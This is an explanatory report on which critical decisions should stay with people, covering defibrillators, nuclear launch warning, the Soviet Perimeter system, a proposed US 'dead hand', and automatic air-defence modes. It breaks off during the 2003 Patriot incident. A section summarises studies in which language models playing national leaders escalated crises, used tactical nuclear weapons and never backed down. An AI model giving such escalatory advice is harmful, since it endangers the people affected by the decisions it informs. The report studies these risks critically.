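# Human control of critical systems: which decisions should never be left to machines, and on what criteria

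## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Human control of critical systems is the area of policy and engineering concerned with which actions a machine may take by itself and which need a responsible person. A critical system is one whose failure or misuse can kill people or stop an essential service, such as an airliner, a power grid or a nuclear arsenal. Machines already act alone in many of these systems. In others, lawmakers and commanders insist that a person decide, even where a machine would be faster.

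Machines differ in whether they may act on what they detect or only report it. An automated external defibrillator is a portable device for treating sudden cardiac arrest. A rescuer sticks two electrode pads to the victim's chest, and the device reads the heart's electrical activity to determine whether a shock can correct the rhythm. If it can, a fully automatic model delivers the shock without anyone pressing a button. A missile warning system also reads sensors and classifies what they register, but in the United States it may only raise the alarm. In a December 2024 clause, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, Congress declared that artificial intelligence (AI) should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by an advocacy group that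 worked on the clause, reads it as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final authorisation.

These two similar tasks come under opposite rules partly because the evidence for automating them differs. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration's review of the Powerheart defibrillators, investigators first ran the rhythm-analysis software as a detector only, with no shocks. Across the whole trial, the software detected all 92 episodes that called for a shock in 117 patients, and it raised 6 false alarms against 1,065 correct all-clears. Its sensitivity (the share of shockable rhythms caught) was 100%, with a lower confidence limit of 96.8%, and its specificity (the share of other rhythms correctly left alone) was 99.4%. The patients wore the device for nearly ten hours each on average, in a calmer setting than a rescue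 on a station platform. The trial still provides a test sample, whereas no one has a comparable sample of nuclear attacks on which to test a warning system.

The harm from an error differs too, since a launch on a false warning could kill millions, while a defibrillator's error directly affects one patient. If the device misses a rhythm it should shock, the patient is roughly where he would have been without it, because defibrillation is the only treatment available for those rhythms. A wrong shock can stop a beating heart, a danger the FDA lists, but a rescuer should already have found the patient unresponsive and without a pulse.

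### Delegation and command authority

Delegating a decision to a machine means letting its output take effect without a person deciding that case. Automation is broader. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as a device independently performing a function that a person used to perform. A missile warning system automates watching the sky, but it does not delegate the decision to launch, because a person must still give the order. Such a system, which informs or recommends while a person formally decides, is decision support.

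Command authority is the recognised power to order an action, with the duty to answer for it. A president has it over nuclear weapons, and a captain has it over an aircraft. A machine cannot have it because it cannot answer for anything. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) observes that no court could punish a robotic weapon. When a decision is delegated to a machine, the machine produces the effect, but the duty to answer for it stays with people who may have had no chance to prevent the harm.

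Many people in the policy debate try to close that split with the phrase "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and concede that it still has no universally accepted definition. Its use has spread anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), for example, lists it among five principles for nuclear forces. In this report, it means that a person has enough understanding, time and power to determine the outcome and answer for it.

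### In, on and out of the loop

The commonest vocabulary for the person's role describes a position relative to a "loop" of sensing and acting.

- With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. A semi-automatic defibrillator advises a shock, and the rescuer has to press the button.
- With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it in time. Some defensive guns fire at incoming munitions by themselves while an operator watches and can halt them.
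- With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no person can intervene in that case. A protective relay on a power line detects a fault and trips the line in a fraction of a second, before anyone could react.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A bystander could in principle pull the pads off before a fully automatic defibrillator fires, but the newest Powerheart can be ready to shock within ten seconds of a pause in chest compressions, and the bystander has no reason to doubt the device. It is unclear whether that person is on the loop or out of it. Human Rights Watch faced the same problem with weapons, and it counts a system as fully autonomous if a person nominally supervises it but the supervision is too limited to matter.

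Governments draw the lines between the three terms in different places. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the terms to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the directive, a weapon is "semi-autonomous", with a human in the loop, if it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. One human selection can therefore cover several engagements, and a "fire and forget" missile qualifies although it guides itself after launch. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) points out that the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons with a human on the loop. So two officials can agree that "autonomous weapons" need restraint but have different weapons in mind.

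### Four functions and ten steps

The loop terms share a weakness: they describe the moment of action and leave out everything that leads up to it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a finer instrument. They divided any task into four functions:

1. gathering information;
2. analysing it;
3. selecting a decision;
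4. acting on the decision.

A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The paper grades the degree on a ten-step scale that Sheridan had earlier developed with William Verplank. The scale best fits choosing a decision and carrying it out, but designers can also grade the other functions from low to high. The loop terms in the right-hand column are an approximate match.

| Step | What the computer does | Loop term |
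|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None: manual work |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Decision support |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Decision support |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Decision support |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop |
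| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Out of the loop |

Automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so the paper does not treat a higher level of automation as progress. It asks designers to consider first how a given level affects the person's workload, attention and skill, and only then how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong outcome would do.

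The semi-automatic defibrillator shows what the model adds. Its electrodes gather the information, and its software analyses the signal and selects "shock" or "no shock". The device performs these three functions almost entirely alone, because the rescuer follows voice and text prompts and usually could not read a heart trace. Only the action, at step 5, requires a person. The rescuer decides to give the shock only in the sense that no current flows until someone presses the button, since they have no independent information about the rhythm and therefore no basis for disagreeing with the device.

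The button lets a rescuer make sure that everyone has moved back before the shock, and the FDA's list of hazards includes shocks to bystanders who are touching the patient. The rescuer therefore controls a different risk from the one that the word "decides" implies. Whether selling a semi-automatic model instead of an automatic one keeps a human in control depends on which of these risks the buyer has in mind.

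A weapon can have the same structure. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment that compared manual work with partial and full automation. In the partly automated condition, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation, and the researchers concluded that pilots should keep control of the release. This result supports leaving people something to do, but it is evidence only about performance. An alert, quick pilot can still release a weapon at an object that only the computer has identified. The relevant test, stated by Liu and Xu, is whether human choices actually shape the outcome. If people always approve what the machine recommends, there is little evidence that their choices do.

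### Setting the rule and deciding the case

People had their say over the shock earlier, when specialists decided which heart rhythms should receive one. An article on HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher's site, sets out the American Heart Association's 1997 recommendations, which class coarse ventricular fibrillation and rapid ventricular tachycardia as shockable, and a normal rhythm, a flat line and several others as non-shockable. The defibrillator applies the specialists' rule to every patient.

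This is how people control most fast or repetitive machinery. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene, interviewed in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), gave the example of a walking robot. No operator chooses where each foot lands, but somebody has chosen to let the robot do so. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) gives a more general account. It defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. In this sense, a cardiologist who has never met the patient can have more control over the treatment than the rescuer kneeling beside the patient.

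The defibrillator illustrates one limit of rule-setting. The 1997 recommendations left fine ventricular fibrillation, a weaker form of the same disorder, in an intermediate category. But a defibrillator must either shock or hold back, so whoever writes its software has to settle what the specialists left open. Greene worries about a larger version of this gap. Someone who tells an employee to solve a problem does not need to forbid murder or spending all the company's money, because the employee already knows not to do these things. A machine with open-ended abilities needs those background assumptions too, and nobody can list them all.

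A rule written by humans does not make every delegation acceptable. A government could write a rule under which missiles launch once sensors report a certain number of incoming warheads. People would have set the rule calmly and in advance, but nobody would decide on the day whether to launch. The defibrillator's rule deserves trust because cardiac arrests recur and resemble one another, and specialists can use records of past cases to correct it. A first nuclear attack would have no precedents that specialists could use to correct the missile rule.

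### Forbidding a delegation and permitting it under conditions

Authorities can prohibit handing a decision to a machine either absolutely, however well the machine performs, or conditionally, until someone has shown that the system meets stated requirements. They can loosen a conditional prohibition as the evidence improves.

Defibrillators fall under conditional permission. The FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator Systems* (2015) required manufacturers to apply for approval, although Powerheart defibrillators had been on sale for more than a decade. The agency approved the Powerheart range in 2018 but accepted the newest model only conditionally, because it found the cybersecurity controls insufficient.

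US policy on autonomous weapons takes the same form and does not ban them, contrary to a common belief. The Congressional Research Service explains that Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean manual control. Covered systems must pass realistic testing, and senior officials must approve them before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch instead wants a treaty that prohibits fully autonomous weapons. Better test results would satisfy the directive but would not exempt a weapon from a treaty ban, which is why the two sides so rarely persuade each other with data.

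A legislature can use both forms at once. Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* summarises a Senate proposal that would prohibit the Department of Defense from using AI to execute a nuclear launch. For autonomous weapons, the same bill would prohibit lethal force only when it is used without "appropriate human judgment and supervision". Congress wrote the existing nuclear clause, from 2024, as a statement of policy about what the use of AI "should not compromise". That is weaker than some descriptions of the clause suggest. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, describes it as requiring human action, and Encode says that it ensures human control.

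### The criteria in dispute

Seven criteria recur in proposals for drawing the line. Irreversibility and scale both favour a human decision, the first when nobody could undo the result and the second when a single error could reach thousands or millions of people. The time available often favours the machine, since a person may be unable to react before the harm arrives. Under a standard of proven reliability, a machine may act alone once tests in realistic conditions show that it performs well enough. Some choices, however, depend on a value judgement about whose interests matter more, which accuracy scores cannot settle. Responsibility requires that somebody can fairly answer for the outcome, and the philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that responsibility could become unclear without human control. Dignity is the objection that no one should die on the output of a process that cannot grasp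 what a life is. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes a closely related human-rights case against weapons that select targets by processing sensor data.

Liu and Xu propose a simpler scheme based on risk, in which the machine acts alone on routine matters, people supervise it on moderate ones, and people make the final decision when the risk is high. The automatic defibrillator does not fit this scheme, because it makes a life-and-death decision itself. It is left to do so because the patient has only minutes, the software has a good record and an error harms few people. A missile warning also leaves little time, but by nearly every other criterion a person should decide.

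## Launching nuclear weapons

An intercontinental missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, and a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than fifteen minutes. A government that wants to fire its own land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them must detect the attack, decide whether to launch, and send the order within that time. Strategists call this policy launch on warning, and it creates most of the pressure to let machines do more of this work.

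### The minutes between warning and launch

The table follows the US sequence for a long-range attack. The times are rough public estimates, and those for the launch itself come from Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer who later studied the procedure.

| Step | Time | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | About a minute | Picks out the heat of rocket engines in satellite data | Watch for faults |
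| Assessment | A few minutes | Combines satellite and radar data, calculates paths and likely targets | Judge whether the attack is real |
| Decision | Under ten minutes | Connects the conference and displays the data | Brief the president, who chooses an option or waits |
| Launch | About 5 minutes for silos, 15 for submarines | Encrypts and distributes the order | Check the order's codes and turn the keys |
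| Flight | Up to half an hour | Guides the missile | Nothing: nobody can recall it |

Software already does nearly all the sensing and much of the analysis. People judge the warning, choose the response and carry it out. AI is now entering the analysis. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, prepared remarks from July 2026, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission because they interpret vast streams of data.

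The deadline for deciding whether to launch is partly a choice. American submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so a president who waits may lose the missiles in silos but can still retaliate much later. Launch on warning avoids that loss but requires the president to decide within minutes, on sensor data alone.

### Two false alarms

On 5 October 1960, displays at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a Soviet missile attack, with a stated certainty of 99.9%. The signals came from a new radar at Thule in Greenland, whose beams had bounced off the moon rising over Norway. The engineers had not programmed the computer to discard echoes from so far away. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for the UN General Assembly, which gave the officers a reason for doubt that no sensor could supply. A surprise attack on the continent where he was staying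 made little sense.

The second alarm came on 26 September 1983 at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow, where the satellite system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. The cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He also knew that the system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, recount that he attributed the warning to computer error and did not pass it up the chain of command. If he had, they argue, the Soviet leadership might have ordered immediate retaliation. Petrov later said he had been far from certain that the alarm was false.

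In both cases people checked the machine's output against something it lacked, such as a leader's travel plans or an idea of how a war would start. That supports the fairly narrow rule that somebody with independent information must be able to reject a warning. It does not show that anyone at the console would do so. Another officer in Petrov's position might have followed procedure. Schwartz and Horowitz fear that the next one will simply trust the machine. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) reports that Horowitz sees this tendency, called automation bias, as an argument against building AI into nuclear command.

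The sample is small and, more seriously, biased towards cases in which war was avoided. If an officer had passed on a false alarm and a nuclear war had followed, few people would be left to record it, so the surviving cases are bound to make human judgement look more reliable than it is. It is also impossible to say how often a better machine would have dismissed the same alarms. Engineers soon corrected the Thule software to allow for the moon, and a computer could have compared Petrov's satellite data with radar data.

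People also cause false alarms. On 9 November 1979 someone mistakenly fed an exercise scenario into the live US warning system, which then displayed an apparent Soviet attack. Officers checked the raw sensor data, found no missiles and stood down within minutes. The check worked because they could examine the data directly instead of relying on the display. A warning system that fuses its data with opaque software would make such a check harder.

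### Perimeter, or the Dead Hand

Late in the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed its leaders. Its name was Perimeter, and Western writers often call it Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked once someone had activated it:

1. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion.
2. If they detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked.
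3. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders had been killed and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

People switched on the Soviet Perimeter system, and a person in the bunker still had to order the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous for this reason, and note that some form of it may still be active. But its designers did fully delegate the decision to transfer command authority. Perimeter could move that authority from one person to another without anyone deciding on the particular transfer.

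The design also weakened the human check it kept. Petrov had radars to consult and superiors to call. The official in the bunker would have learned from the system itself that an explosion had occurred and that nobody was answering. An accident with one warhead and a severed cable could have produced the same two reports. Nobody knows how much a junior officer sealed in the bunker would have doubted them.

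Perimeter had one advantage over launch on warning: it responded to explosions rather than predictions of them, so a false alarm caused by the rising moon could not have triggered it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, later defended it on similar grounds, arguing that leaders who know retaliation is assured can wait out a doubtful alarm. On this view, a partly automated system slows decisions at the top, where they would otherwise be most rushed.

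### The case for automated retaliation

Few scholars want machines to launch nuclear weapons, but the idea has American supporters. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed a US "dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically, to deter nuclear attacks on Washington. Deterrence depends on the attacker believing that the victim will strike back. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that some analysts think this belief is eroding because hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones shorten the time available to respond. An attacker might hope to destroy the command system before anyone gives an order, or to panic leaders into giving a bad one. Striking quickly would give the attacker no advantage if a machine would retaliate regardless.

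Supporters also expect AI to improve the warning by processing more data more efficiently. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that this could help, though less against a country with a small arsenal, because there is less data to process.

The strongest objection to using machine learning for launch decisions is that there have been too few nuclear attacks to train and test a system on. Developers could use simulations, but these contain only the situations their designers imagined, so the system's first real test would be an actual attack. Engineers can read the rules that a hard-coded system such as Perimeter follows, whereas a learned system can fail for reasons that nobody can trace.

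Speed makes a failure in an automated launch system harder to contain. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Schwartz and Horowitz contrast the market's recovery with the use of even one nuclear weapon. A hacker might also trigger a launch to start a war between two enemies, or an attacker might disable the system first, removing the retaliation it was built to provide.

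Even if all of these faults could be fixed, a country whose submarines would survive an attack does not need a machine to guarantee its response. The published summary of ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast discussion, extends this reasoning to conclude that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command, "but Russia does". The deterrence argument is strongest for states that fear losing their leaders and most of their weapons in one blow, but those states would not necessarily build the safest systems. The United States would do better to stop depending on a response within a short deadline than to automate that response.

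### Automated threats in an experiment

Another argument for automation is that it could make nuclear threats more credible. A leader who threatens nuclear war to win a dispute is hard to believe, since carrying out the threat against another nuclear power would be close to suicide. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, provided the other can still turn. Handing the launch decision to a computer would similarly remove the leader's ability to back down.

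Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether the people being threatened would react as this theory predicts. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin keeps the decision to launch, and in the other he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect the NATO attack. In both versions British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

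The researchers ran the experiment three times.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions shown to each person | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% for both |
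| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary threat. Overall support for defying Putin was still between 42% and 47%, so automation shifted opinion without reversing it. The first study also explicitly told participants that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The researchers dropped that sentence from the later versions because a real system might include an override. Omitting it also made the study a harder test of the theory.

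The MPs backed down more often when the threat was automated, although they did not find it more believable. In theory, people back down because they find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved and chose to avoid the worst outcome, or that they thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Seeing both versions may also have led some MPs to guess what the researchers were comparing, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in defence of this design.

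In the scenario, Putin also has proof that the system exists and is running, which a real leader would struggle to obtain. A leader could claim to have given up control without having done so. Schwartz and Horowitz mention demonstrations and public announcements as ways to support the claim, and leave the effect of doubt to later research. All three samples were British, the crisis was imaginary, and participants faced no consequences. The findings show that a reckless government might see an advantage in automation, but they are poor evidence that the advantage would hold up in a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz insist that states should not build such systems.

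The automated threat in this scenario protects a conquest. Much the same machinery could carry out a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack or a threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia. Other governments therefore have a strong reason to care about a rival's dead hand, even if its owner calls it defensive.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also run simulations in which language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, lead imaginary countries. No nuclear-armed government has announced plans to let such a model order a launch, but the simulations matter because a staff officer might ask a model for advice.

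*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in simulations of eight fictional nations. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations for fourteen turns, choosing from a fixed list of actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. The simulations began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models showed some escalation, often through arms races and in jumps that were hard to predict. Nuclear strikes were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

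That study had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on a good deal, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with details of the set-up.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play rival leaders in a series of nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in nearly every game, but they rarely launched a full-scale nuclear attack. No model ever chose to give in, even when losing badly, and threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance.

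The models in these simulations chose from menus that the researchers had written, in a game whose text may have resembled fiction or strategy exercises in their training data, so the results do not give the odds of nuclear war under AI advice. A different menu or prompt might have led the models to escalate less. Payne's models faced only other models, so his games do not show what happens when an official reads the advice and rejects it. The simulations do show that a fluent model is not necessarily a cautious one. Anyone proposing to use a model to advise a nuclear headquarters should have to show how its advice changes when the wording of the question changes.

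### What governments have promised

The broadest American pledge is in the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. The administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to start or end nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the pledge covers the warning and advice that precede a launch as well as the launch itself. Britain, France and the United States made a similar joint commitment in a paper for that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

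Later texts are narrower. The congressional clause of December 2024 and the Senate's proposed prohibition concern only how a president's decision is carried out. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the two countries' first joint statement on the subject, but it was one sentence in the account of a meeting, and it didn't define control or provide a way to verify it. Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

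The United Nations took up the subject in 2025, in an effort led by Mexico. The United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as co-sponsors of the original draft. The operative text, printed in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI, until states have eliminated the weapons.

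The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly then adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) dates the adoption to 1 December 2025 and gives the resolution's number as 80/23. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They include all of the world's nine nuclear-armed states except China, India and Pakistan.

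The NPT's 2026 review conference was another opportunity to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, but it failed to do so, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the conference ended in May without consensus.

On 19 October 2026, Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that India holds to the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". He also acknowledged "real questions" about AI in nuclear command and control (News India Times, 2026). Like the sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on, the principle covers only the decision to use the weapons.

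### Why supporters of human control voted no

Britain, France and the United States voted against a resolution demanding human control, although all three had already promised it. France delivered their joint explanation. The resolution's wording and other delegations' statements suggest several likely reasons for their objection.

A pledge about the president's decision is narrower than a demand for human control over nuclear command systems as a whole. These systems include satellites, radios, encryption and a great deal of routine software. The pledge leaves a government free to automate most of this, while the demand could apply to any of it, depending on who interprets "control and oversight". Switzerland voted for the resolution but complained that the text did not take account of what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons, according to an automatic transcript of the United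 Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

Governments also disagree about disarmament. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate introduced the draft by saying that its measures had to be understood in the expectation of complete nuclear disarmament, which he called the only guarantee against the weapons. Governments that rely on nuclear deterrence routinely resist this language. Egypt, by contrast, voted in favour but regretted that the sponsors had given up much of the text's ambition on disarmament to win over the nuclear states, which "still elected to turn their back".

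Some delegations also found the text too gloomy about AI. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland thought the resolution could have included more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It abstained on one paragraph of the preamble, which it thought confused general digital failures with dangers specific to AI. The full Assembly passed that paragraph by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

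Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States also opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, after voting for a similar one in 2024. Its delegation objected that the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Klare regards the vote on nuclear command as consistent with this objection. If he is right, Washington objected more to the UN setting the rule than to the rule itself.

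The votes against the draft were still not harmless. Mexico had stressed that its draft created no new body and cost nothing, so the opponents rejected a fairly cheap commitment. But the vote count is a poor guide to which states would keep a person in charge of a launch, because most of the states that voted yes have no nuclear weapons, and one opponent, the United States, had made the most detailed pledge to do so.

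### Warning and advice

States find it easiest to make promises about the moment of decision. A government could keep all of these promises and still install software that discards sensor readings as noise, estimates the probability of an attack and ranks the president's options. The president would then decide alone and with full authority, but in under ten minutes and based on what the software had let through.

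*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists machine miscalculation and the bypassing of human barriers to escalation among the risks that recent studies associate with AI in this field. Klare reports that experts, including former military officials, warn that false or corrupted data could "poison" the systems on which leaders rely. In *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026), the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto argues that fast AI processing could shorten the time leaders have to deliberate and look for a way out. Faster analysis could equally give them more time to think, if governments chose to use it that way. Fausto accepts that AI might also identify threats more accurately. A better program at Thule, for example, would not have mistaken the moon for a missile attack.

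Banning software from early warning would therefore be a mistake, and it is decades too late to do so. The harder task is to preserve what the officers had in 1960 and 1983: evidence from outside the system and the authority to act on it. Of the American texts, the 2022 review comes closest to requiring this, as it promises a human in the loop for actions that inform the president. But an officer could technically satisfy that requirement by approving a machine's summary without seeing the raw data.

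## Air and missile defence systems that fire on their own

For decades, governments that promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear launches have owned conventional weapons that can fire without one. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report on military AI, names three American examples. Phalanx is a gun that protects a ship at close range, Aegis is the radar and missile system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot is the US Army's ground-based missile battery. They are designed to stop incoming missiles and aircraft, sometimes within seconds. Patriot batteries have killed allied aircrew, and an Aegis cruiser shot down an airliner, although a person turned the firing key in that case.

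### How the automatic mode works

The computer in such a system works through four steps.

1. **Detect.** The radar picks up an object, and the computer joins successive echoes into a track with a position, speed and direction.
2. **Classify.** The computer compares the track with stored criteria for each kind of threat. It also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer.
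3. **Rank.** It orders the hostile tracks by urgency and assigns interceptors to them.
4. **Fire.** It launches an interceptor and guides it to the target.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the operators' role in this sequence in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, so the human is on the loop. In both modes, operators should contribute what the radar cannot supply, such as the knowledge that a friendly patrol is due home, and they can still abort an interceptor in flight. Raytheon, the manufacturer, blurs the distinction by describing Patriot as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override", a phrase quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*,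 because a person who can only override is on the loop.

Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile, and its owners would have tolerated mistakes in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft, where Hawley found the logic too "brittle" to handle ambiguous tracks. In 1984 the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, because a ballistic missile engagement was too fast and complicated for an operator to run by hand. Hawley warned the Army in 1992 against relying on the mode, but by his account the warning had no effect.

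### How much time a person has

Whether a crew can approve each shot depends on distance and speed. Suppose a ship detects a threat at range *R*, approaching at speed *v*, and must destroy it at distance *d* or farther. Its interceptors average speed *u*, and the system needs *s* seconds to track and classify the threat and launch. Then:

time left for a person = (*R* − *d*) ÷ *v* − *d* ÷ *u* − *s*

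The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that interceptors from the cruiser USS Vincennes took 21 seconds to reach a target 8 nautical miles away. Their average speed, about 700 metres per second, is used here for *u*. The other values are round assumptions: the ship must destroy the threat at least 5 km away, and it needs 10 seconds for tracking and classification and 5 for the launch.

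The curve of the earth hides a supersonic missile flying just above the waves until it is about 30 km away. At 900 metres per second, it covers the next 25 km in 28 seconds. The interceptor's flight takes 7 of those seconds and the system's own work takes 15, which leaves 6 seconds for a person.

| Threat | Speed | Detected at | Time until it is 5 km away | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
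| Supersonic missile, low | 900 m/s | 30 km | 28 s | 6 s |
| Subsonic missile, low | 300 m/s | 30 km | 83 s | 61 s |
| Supersonic missile, high | 900 m/s | 150 km | 161 s | 139 s |
| Propeller drone | 50 m/s | 30 km | 500 s | 478 s |

In six seconds an operator can press a button but can hardly check anything first. In a minute the operator can ask another unit a question, if the radio works, and in eight minutes can make a real decision. Leaving time for a second shot in case the first misses shortens the time to decide. Against the subsonic missile it falls from 61 seconds to about 44, and against the low supersonic one there is no time for a second shot even if nobody pauses to decide.

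These figures also overstate how much time the person deciding has, because the crew uses up some of it passing information along. Vincennes detected its target just over seven minutes before the decision to fire. The captain learned of a possible threat about four minutes before the decision, and the general who reviewed the case estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

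### Patriot in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

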